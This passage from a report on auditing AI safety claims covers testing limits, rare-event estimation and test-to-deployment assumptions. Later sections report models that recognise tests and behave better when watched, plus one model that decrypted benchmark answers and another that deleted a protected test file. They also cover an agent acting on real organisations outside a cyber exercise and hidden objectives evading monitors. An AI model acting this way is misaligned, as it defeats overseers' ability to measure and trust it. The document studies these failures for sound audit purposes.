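A controlled trial that finds no effect needs the same careful reading. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading mid-2025 language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers running.

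Four of the people with the models (5.2%) and five of those without them (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Whether this supports a claim of absence depends on the threshold. Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives an interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference. An auditor could therefore use the trial to certify that those models fell short of a ten-point rise, the threshold in the example at the beginning, but not that they fell short of doubling the rate. Even if the models had doubled it, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time.

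The partial results lean towards a benefit. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without. A pooled analysis of all five tasks, which the researchers designed after seeing the results, estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

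Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion but gave a modest benefit. That is a fair summary, but a shorter one could easily misstate "no significant difference" as "no uplift". The result also covers only novices using mid-2025 models, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Engineers met this problem in aviation, where a common requirement for critical software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate such a rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or about 340 years for a thousand copies running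 in parallel.

Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of reducing testing by running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, simultaneous failures would be extremely rare. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes on difficult inputs, and showing that the programs fail independently would take about as much testing as the method was meant to save. An auditor who multiplies the miss rates of several AI safeguards also assumes that they fail independently.

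Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If an auditor initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then after *n* clean tests the probability that the next *m* uses are also clean is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is about one half, so a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A model used ten million times a day reaches 3,000 uses in 26 seconds. After 3,000 clean tests, this auditor should give the model about even odds of getting through its first 26 seconds of deployment without a failure, and a 0.03% chance of getting through the first day.

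Other evidence can justify more optimism, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence, not the tests. Littlewood and Strigini observe that someone who expects a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand must have nearly believed it before testing.

How much a clean record adds depends on which failure rates the auditor considered plausible. Suppose two auditors both think there is a 50% chance that a model cannot fail at all. The first thinks that if it can fail, every failure rate is equally likely. After 3,000 clean tests, this auditor's confidence that the model cannot fail rises to 99.97%, because most of those rates would have produced a failure. The second thinks that if the model can fail, it does so once in a million uses. The same tests raise this auditor's confidence only to 50.07%.

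Testing can't rule out small failure rates, so prior evidence is most useful when it can. Filtering the necessary knowledge out of the training data might provide such evidence. Successfully training a model to refuse does not, because the model typically still has a small chance of giving a harmful answer.

Public use provides far more trials than any audit, but only after release. Ten million uses with no reported failures would limit the failure rate to about three in ten million if people noticed and reported every failure, or about three in 100,000 if they noticed and reported only 1%. Even the second limit is about 30 times lower than the limit from 3,000 perfectly graded tests with no failures.

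### Making rare failures common

Some methods estimate probabilities too small for plain sampling by using more information about the model. Importance sampling draws answers from a distribution in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, *Q*(*x*) the probability under the altered model, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of

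*h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

over answers drawn from the altered model. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered copy does so half the time. If the copy has made every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, each one counts as 1/5,000. Half the answers are harmful, so the average is 1/10,000.

Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by adding a refusal-weakening vector to the activations. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But they checked the estimates against only 10,000 plain samples per request, which would usually contain no examples of anything much rarer than one in 10,000.

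The correction works only if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. In practice, the altered model also has to produce each kind of harmful answer reasonably often. If it almost never produces one kind, most runs will miss that kind and give an estimate that is too low, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the samples.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random prompts make a model produce a particular token. They ran the model more than four billion times to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. Their importance sampling searches for prompts that make the token more likely.

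Activation extrapolation can estimate how likely a model is to produce a given token without finding a single prompt that makes it do so. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

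Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for an input that produces a rare output can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A hidden trigger protected by cryptography would be similarly hard to find. But the experiments used models with one to four layers and a single token of output, so they are a long way from estimating how often a frontier model would sabotage a project.

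### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a smaller test set to predict how likely the worst of many future queries is to elicit a behaviour. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the behaviour. These probabilities differ from query to query even if every sampled answer was harmless. Among the highest ones, −log *Q*(*n*) tends to fall as a power of *n*, where *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds.

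Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

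The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models in the main experiment, 72% of forecasts were within that range, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

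Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast over two orders of magnitude, and it could help a developer decide where to look for problems. But it is too imprecise to show that a rate is below a threshold unless the margin is large. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model, which would break that assumption.

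### Splitting a rare event into steps

A probability of one in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of one in ten. Splitting methods use this by dividing the path to a failure into stages. They estimate the chance of getting from each stage to the next, copying the samples that progress and dropping those that don't.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated the probabilities of rare tokens by fitting a distribution to activations, and compared their method with existing ones on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. In their tests, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens and so returned zero, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It is unbiased only if the fitted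 distribution is correct, and they traced some large underestimates to a poor fit.

The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid false assurance may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, although it is not guaranteed to do so on a new model.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) group partly written answers at intervals, either by the model's activations or by how harmful the answers look so far. They continue more answers from small groups and fewer from large ones, and adjust each answer's weight to compensate. They prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased. The original model writes all the text, so the method doesn't need an altered copy.

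On one story prompt, the reference probability of a toxic continuation was 1.24 in 100,000. The best-performing version averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was larger, at 2.00 in 100,000. This version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while a version that grouped answers only by their harmfulness score was less than half as efficient. The reference probability is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, because only about 13 of the roughly one million sampled stories were toxic.

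Liu and colleagues also tested widening the definition of harm after collecting the samples. Their method could reuse its samples, with errors of 1% to 14% for the widest definition. The method of Angell and colleagues, whose samples came from a model aimed at the narrower definition, gave an estimate less than half the true rate.

### Estimates and guarantees

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many runs, but an auditor who runs it once can get an estimate that is far off. If a failure has a probability of one in 100,000, the share of failures in 1,000 plain samples is an unbiased estimate of that probability, but it is zero 99% of the time and at least 100 times too high otherwise. An estimate can support a certificate only if it comes with a bound that holds at a stated error rate, such as the zero-failure bound.

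Some published guarantees limit how far a risk estimate can be too high, but an auditor worried about false assurance needs to know how far it can be too low. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a splitting method to estimate how often a chatbot would produce harmful answers if a small fraction of its users were attackers. It proves an "upper envelope": with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimate is no more than 1/*δ* times the true probability. Rearranged, this is a lower limit on the risk. With *δ* = 5%, an estimate of one in 10,000 means that the true probability is probably at least one in 200,000, but the guarantee doesn't limit how much higher it could be.

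The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but those values were uncertain by about 28%, so the close agreement is partly luck. The method also needs labelled examples from the kind of attack it is measuring. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a second kind without adjusting it, the error was about 42%.

Nazeri and colleagues compute lower limits on the probability of a harmful answer, and these limits have no error rate. They treat a model's possible answers to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If the first token has probability 10%, the next 2% and the next 1%, and the text is harmful by then, at least two answers in 100,000 are harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far gives a total that cannot exceed the true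 probability.

To find those branches quickly, the search favours partial answers whose activations resemble those of harmful text. If this guidance is poor, the search finds fewer branches and the lower bound is smaller, but still valid. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, plain sampling found nothing harmful and gave a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0 to about 10%. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 1.3 in a million at one temperature setting.

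The proof's value depends on how harm is defined. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so a warning that mentioned nitric acid could count. A language model also gives almost every text some probability, so a lower limit above zero shows little. For a question about nitroglycerin, the highest such limit for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about three in 100 trillion. A presence claim therefore needs a lower limit that reaches the threshold in the audit claim.

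The search cannot rule out harmful answers, because the branches it has not explored may contain them. To show that harmful answers have a probability below one in a million, the auditor would have to find harmless branches that make up more than 99.9999% of the total probability. Answers of up to 128 tokens have far too many branches for that, so an auditor who needs an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer still has to get it from samples.

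## From test results to deployment

A limit computed from samples describes the model under test conditions. To apply it to a released model, an auditor has to assume that the probabilities measured in tests also limit those in deployment, which is called the transport assumption. More tests of the same kind can't check this assumption, because it concerns how the tests relate to real use.

### The ratio bound

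Let *x* be everything that determines one use of the model, including its instructions, the conversation and the tools it can reach. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model then fails, and let *T*(*x*) and *D*(*x*) be the probabilities of *x* in testing and in deployment. If no input is more than *R* times as likely in deployment as in testing, then *D*(*x*) ≤ *R* × *T*(*x*) for every *x*, and

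deployment failure rate = Σ *D*(*x*)*f*(*x*) ≤ *R* × Σ *T*(*x*)*f*(*x*) = *R* × test failure rate.

The table applies this to a model with invented usage figures.

| Kind of use | Share of tests | Share of deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 60% | 69% | 1.15 |
| Coding | 39% | 25% | 0.64 |
| Long agent tasks | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Tasks with a tool released after the audit | 0% | 1% | No limit |

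Without the last row, *R* would be 5, so 3,000 clean tests would limit the deployment failure rate to 0.5% instead of 0.1%. A model that fails in 10% of long agent tasks and never elsewhere would reach that limit, with a failure rate of 0.1% in tests and 0.5% in deployment.

The last row makes *R* infinite because it divides a positive share by zero. The auditor has to assume that the model always fails on any use that the tests could not have drawn, which here raises the limit to 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%.

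An auditor who expects a kind of use to grow can test it more heavily. If long agent tasks made up 10% of the tests, ordinary questions 55% and coding 35%, the largest ratio among the tested kinds would be about 1.25. The auditor still has to forecast the deployment shares, probably from the use of earlier models.

Exact prompts rarely repeat, so the auditor has to estimate *R* for kinds of use, as the table does. This adds the assumption that the model fails no more often on real uses of a kind than on tests of that kind. The assumption is false if the model can tell real uses from tests and behaves differently. Suppose each input included the computer's name, and every test ran on a computer whose name no customer's computer had. No exact input from deployment could then occur in testing, so *R* would be infinite for exact inputs even if every ratio in the table were 1.

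### A dangerous task with several milestones

A model that fails once at a dangerous task may get many more attempts after release. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what an auditor can prove about those later attempts when every test run fails. They consider a task with *k* milestones that an agent must pass in order, such as obtaining an account, renting a server and copying files to it. The auditor sets up the situation at the start of each milestone and runs the agent from there several times, and it fails every time. In deployment, the agent gets *B* attempts, each at a single milestone.

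Suppose first that every attempt succeeds with the same small probability *p*. The risk of completing the task depends on what a failure costs:

- **Every failure resets all progress.** The agent has to succeed *k* times in a row. Such a run can end at attempt *k*, *k* + 1 and so on up to *B*, which gives *B* − *k* + 1 possible positions. Each has probability *pᵏ*, so the risk is at most (*B* − *k* + 1)*pᵏ*, or about *B*·*pᵏ* when *B* is much larger than *k*.
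- **The agent keeps its progress.** A failure costs only the attempt, so the agent needs any *k* successes among *B* attempts. There are C(*B*, *k*) ways to choose those attempts, which is about *Bᵏ*/*k*! when *B* is much larger than *k*. Each choice has probability *pᵏ* of succeeding throughout, so the risk is about (*B*·*p*)ᵏ/*k*!.

The approximation for full reset requires the expected number of complete successes, *B*·*pᵏ*, to be small, and the one for kept progress requires the expected number of milestones passed, *B*·*p*, to be small. With four milestones, *p* = 0.1% and 100 attempts, the risk is about one in 10 billion under full reset and about one in 240,000 when the agent keeps its progress. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under reset but multiplies it by about 16 when progress is kept.

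An auditor doesn't know *p*, and it may differ between milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work through a record of four milestones with ten failures at each:

1. They consider every combination of four success probabilities under which 40 failures would have at least a 2.5% chance. This gives the certificate 97.5% confidence.
2. Among those combinations, the product of the four probabilities is largest when all four are equal. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 2.5% gives *p* ≈ 8.8%.
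3. Under full reset, the completion risk is therefore at most (*B* − 3) × 0.0881⁴. This stays below 1% up to *B* = 169.

The formula is slightly too cautious because it counts some overlapping runs that the reset rule makes impossible. A computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk raises the limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures certify a risk of at most 1% for only 10 attempts.

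In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone of a task called "Implement paper". Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this record to illustrate the calculation and don't certify either model.

More testing helps much less when progress is kept. The table shows how many attempts a clean record certifies at the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence. The full-reset figures come from the formula, and the kept-progress figures come from the exact risk.

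| Milestones | Failures observed at each | Attempts certified, full reset | Attempts certified, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Suppose a deployed model will attempt a four-milestone task a million times, and the auditor wants the risk that it ever completes the task to be at most one in 10,000. The auditor would need about 1,200 clean tests if every attempt starts from scratch, and about 16 million if progress carries over between attempts.

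Real tasks often fall between these cases, because an agent may save its progress at only some milestones. If it saves once, after completing two of the four, the risk is about *B*²*p*⁴/2. As the number of attempts grows, the agent becomes almost certain to complete the short stretches between saved points, and only the longest stretches still limit the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for very rare risks and many attempts, the most efficient audit divides nearly all its tests equally among the milestones in the stretches that are still hard to complete.

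An agent that can write files and notes will probably keep much of its progress, so an auditor should have a specific reason for assuming that its progress fully resets. This assumption makes the certificate look far stronger without adding evidence about the model.

### One hidden cause

The transport assumption in this calculation requires that, after every possible history of earlier attempts, the next attempt in deployment is no more likely to succeed than it was in the audit. Having the same average success rate for each milestone in both settings is not enough.

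Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why with a task that has two milestones and allows two attempts, with progress kept between them. Suppose a hidden cause, such as an administrator's password left in a readable file, is present in a fraction *r* of deployments, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. When each milestone is tested separately in a fresh deployment, the agent passes with probability *r*. A model that treats the attempts as independent therefore gives a completion risk of *r*². But the agent passes both milestones whenever the password is there, so the true risk is *r*. If *r* is 1%, the calculated risk is one in 10,000 and the true risk is one in 100.

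The same problem can invalidate the certificate for four milestones. If a common cause is present 8.8% of the time, independently in each test, the agent still has a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 tests. In deployment, it would complete the task in its first four attempts 8.8% of the time, although the certificate limits the risk to 1%. If the auditor's prepared situations never contain the password, the agent is certain to fail every test, so the 97.5% confidence level provides no assurance.

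Butler and Finelli's objection to relying on independently written programs applies here too, because the tests don't show that the attempts are independent. The assumption can also fail if an agent learns from its mistakes between attempts, finds a route that skips a milestone, or creates situations for itself that differ from the prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete a whole task.

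### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises tests can break the transport assumption even if the tests match real use in subject and difficulty. Suppose it never fails when it thinks it is in a test, and otherwise fails equally often in tests and in deployment. If it recognises a share *a* of tests and mistakes a share *b* of real uses for tests, then

deployment failure rate / test failure rate = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*).

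Suppose a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises half the tests, the risk in deployment is twice the risk measured in testing. If it recognises 99% of them, the risk is 100 times what was measured, and if it recognises all of them, the test results put no upper limit on the risk.

Recognising a test can make a model look more capable, not just safer. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, which would inflate its measured search ability. Recognition doesn't distort the results if the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published constitution. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a model recognises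 tests and how much its behaviour then changes.

### Measuring recognition inside the model

Reading a model's output gives an incomplete count of how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using a tool that turns activations into short descriptions, much as natural language autoencoders do. The researchers first removed audit transcripts whose set-up mentioned testing or monitoring. They then used the tool to describe the activation at the start of each of the model's turns, and a language model judged whether the description referred to a test.

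| Evidence of test recognition | Share of audit turns |
|---|---|
| None, in activations or output | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Present, and usually not mentioned in the output | 7.6% |

As a comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from 465 transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using the model for coding. They found recognition in seven turns (about 0.3%), and the model never mentioned it. The gap suggests that the descriptions respond to something about tests, but the two sets also differ in subject. Anthropic accepts that spurious recognition might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

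In one audit, a simulated credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary and dismissed the need for a power of attorney in a way that hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently mentioned a crisis line. In its written reasoning, it treated the customer as a real person, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the conversation as an AI safety test.

With the average rates of 7.6% and 0.3%, the formula above gives a ratio of only 1.08, even if the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. But the ratio for a particular behaviour could be enormous if the model recognised nearly all tests of it. Recognition was especially common in some scenarios, including those that test whether a model would resist being shut down. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others, which is mildly reassuring.

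The measurements are uncertain. A probe for test recognition was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Two tools also gave conflicting results on a training transcript in which the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but a sparse autoencoder found no feature for one. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature, but did not test whether thinking about a grader influenced what the model did.

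### What happened when researchers suppressed recognition

To estimate the effect on behaviour, Anthropic's researchers weakened the representation of being tested and repeated the audit:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one idea, such as whether an agent recognises that someone is testing it.
2. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other to get a direction for that idea.
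3. They pushed the model's activations away from this direction in every layer, and compared the results with pushes along unrelated directions.

The experiment used three directions, representing the concepts of being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The push along each direction was a tenth the size of a typical activation in the middle layer, roughly the largest that didn't make the outputs strange.

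With the suppression, an early version of Mythos Preview mentioned tests less often and behaved somewhat worse. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. The model also cooperated slightly more with harmful instructions from application developers and deceived users slightly more, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without the suppression.

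The earlier experiment on Opus 4.6 had a similar result, with modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes two explanations from Anthropic. One is that the model is more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. The other is that noticing something staged is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would show the same caution in deployment.

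Only the first explanation means the tests understate the risk. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very difficult to find out which explanation is right. An auditor could, for example, check whether the representation is as active in real attempts at misuse as in simulated ones. If it is, the deployed model still has the protection that the experiment removed.

The experiments also can't put an upper limit on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, suppression made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had much less effect on unstated recognition. The model might therefore have behaved considerably worse if it had believed the situation was real. The directions come from prompts that researchers wrote, so they may miss whatever the model uses to recognise a test. The researchers also did not repeat the experiment on the final version of Mythos Preview.

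### Newer models

Models have since come to recognise tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour so far were modest. Anthropic also called the rates of test recognition for Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized".

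For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for recognition. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects recognition to a concrete choice the model made. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results.

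| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and doesn't require any effect on the model's choices. cheema objects that the wording leaves the prevalence unclear and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of recognition's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. That is a serious omission for an audit claim. If recognition shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts and always prevented a failure, the true failure rate could be about 1.75 times the measured one. If recognition usually made no difference to safety, the true rate could be close to the measured one.

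A simple outside experiment found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, so this is also evidence about the model Anthropic audited.

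If Fable 5.2 recognised every test as clearly as it did with the extra line, an auditor would have to multiply the measured rate by about five to match the rate without the line. The real correction could be smaller, because most tests aren't labelled as tests, or larger, because the version without the line might still have looked like a test. The work took a couple of days and varied one line in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the method needs only black-box access, and an auditor could apply it to many tasks. It would also be useful to make tests progressively more like real use and see whether the failure rate rises.

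### Changes after the audit

The transport assumption can hold on the day of release and fail later. The simplest cause is a change in how people use the model. In the invented example at the start of this section, if long agent tasks grew from 5% to 20% of use, *R* would rise from 5 to 20, and the limit on the failure rate for the tested uses would rise from 0.5% to 2%. The developer can track such changes in its usage records and recalculate the limit. Other changes produce inputs that the tests could not have contained, or alter the model itself.

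In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the safeguards used in Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Those actions would have been impossible on a sealed network, so clean runs there, however many, would not have measured the risk of giving the model internet access.

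Anthropic later assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A certificate that lists the model's permitted tools would at least make clear that connecting a new tool requires another audit.

**Further training.** The ratio bound assumes that *f*(*x*), the chance of failure on a given input, stays the same. Training changes the weights and therefore *f*, so matching the test inputs to deployment is no longer enough. The auditor could try to bound the change by comparing the model's answers before and after training. For a given prompt, the total variation distance between the two versions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same set of answers. Harmful answers are one such set, so the failure rate can rise by at most the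 average distance over the prompts people use.

This bound is valid but rarely helpful. To guarantee that a failure rate of 0.1% at most doubles, the auditor would have to show that the average distance is at most 0.1%. Almost any training with a noticeable effect would exceed that, even if it made the model safer, because the distance also counts harmless changes in wording. Testing the new version is usually easier.

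Outside auditors often have to test an earlier version of a model than the one released. METR (2026) published its summary of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day the model came out, but its observations were of an early snapshot and dated from 23 September. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Applying this judgement to the released version requires assuming that the training in between did not matter.

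**Longer tasks.** Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests of 100 steps each. If steps are independent and equally likely to fail, the limit of 0.1% on its failure rate per task implies a limit of about 0.001% per step, and a task of 1,000 steps would fail at most about 1% of the time. But no test ran past step 100, and the failure rate could be higher after that because the model may have accumulated errors, forgotten an instruction or gained access it lacked at the start.

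## Materiality: how much unexplained computation is tolerable

Even if a model and its uses never changed, an auditor would still have to decide how much unexplained computation to tolerate. Financial auditors face a similar decision. They examine a small share of a company's transactions but give an opinion on the accounts as a whole. They aim for reasonable assurance instead of certainty, and they decide in advance how large an error must be to matter. An AI auditor might hope to set a similar tolerance for the opaque part of a model.

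### How large an error has to be

*Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010) is a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards auditors use in many countries. Under it, an error is material if, alone or together with other errors, it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from a percentage, and the standard gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation, though auditors may choose higher or lower figures. For a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $15 million, 5% is $750,000.

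Two overstatements of $400,000 would each be below that figure but together would exceed it. The auditor will probably also miss some errors. Auditors therefore plan their work around a lower figure, called performance materiality, which leaves a margin for errors that add up or go undetected.

Auditors also set a tolerable misstatement for each account. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of companies listed in the US. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines tolerable misstatement as the most error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong, once errors in other accounts are included. The manufacturer's auditor might set it at $500,000 for customer invoices.

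### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides it into three parts:

- **Inherent risk:** a material error arises in the first place.
- **Control risk:** the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch it.
- **Detection risk:** the auditor's procedures miss it too.

Auditors often write this as a product:

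audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

The PCAOB offers a more detailed version of the product as a planning aid. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and assumes inherent risk is 100%. Suppose also that the company's controls miss half of material errors, and that broad comparisons, such as this year's revenue against last year's, miss 30% of the errors that remain. The tests of individual transactions can then miss up to 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, of the errors that get past both. With no evidence from controls or comparisons, the limit would be 5%.

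The same formula can describe an AI audit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, a monitoring system misses half of such models, and an audit misses 42% of them, as the best AuditBench tool did. The chance that a model has a hidden objective and both miss it is 10% × 50% × 42%, or 2.1%.

This calculation assumes that the audit does equally well on the models the monitor missed. If every model that evades the audit also evades the monitor, the figure is 4.2%. A model that hides its objective well could easily evade both, so the auditor needs to know the audit's detection rate on models the monitor missed.

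### Sampling by the dollar

Monetary-unit sampling tests an account by sampling dollars instead of invoices. Kenneth Stringer of Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented an early version in 1963, because ordinary statistical methods work badly when few items contain errors. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* (National Academies Press) simulates this problem with 1% of items wrong and a sample of 100 items. The true error exceeded the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

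Suppose a company's invoices total $10 million and the tolerable misstatement is $500,000. An auditor expects no errors and wants 95% confidence that the invoices are not overstated by more than $500,000.

1. List the invoices and number every dollar in them from 1 to 10 million.
2. Draw 60 of those dollars at random.
3. Check the whole invoice that each dollar belongs to.
4. If every invoice is correct, conclude that the total overstatement is below $500,000.

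The number 60 comes from the zero-failure bound, 3 × 10/0.5. If the invoices are overstated by $500,000 in total, and none by more than its own amount, the overstated invoices must add up to at least $500,000, or 5% of the dollars. The chance that none of 60 random dollars comes from these invoices is therefore at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%.

Partial errors are easier to find. If each wrong invoice is overstated by only 10%, the wrong invoices must total $5 million, and 60 draws will almost certainly hit one.

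When the auditor does find an error, its percentage matters more than its dollar amount. Each of the 60 sampled dollars represents about $167,000 of the account. A $1,000 invoice overstated by $100 is 10% wrong, so the auditor projects an error of about $16,700. Stringer's method raises the upper limit from $500,000 to about $528,000, so the auditor would need more evidence before accepting the account.

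Evidence from elsewhere can reduce the sample. If controls and comparisons allow the tests a 33% miss rate, 22 dollars are enough.

### The premises, tested on a neural network

Applying materiality to a model's internals is not an established method, and none of the interpretability studies discussed so far attempts it. To see whether it could work, an auditor would have to check the premises behind monetary-unit sampling:

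1. Every item is on the list.
2. Every item has a known size.
3. No item can be overstated by more than its size.

Sampling recorded invoices can't reveal a sale that the company never recorded. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, tells auditors in its financial audit manual to look for missing items in an independent source. For example, they can pick deliveries from a shipping log and check that each appears in the sales records.

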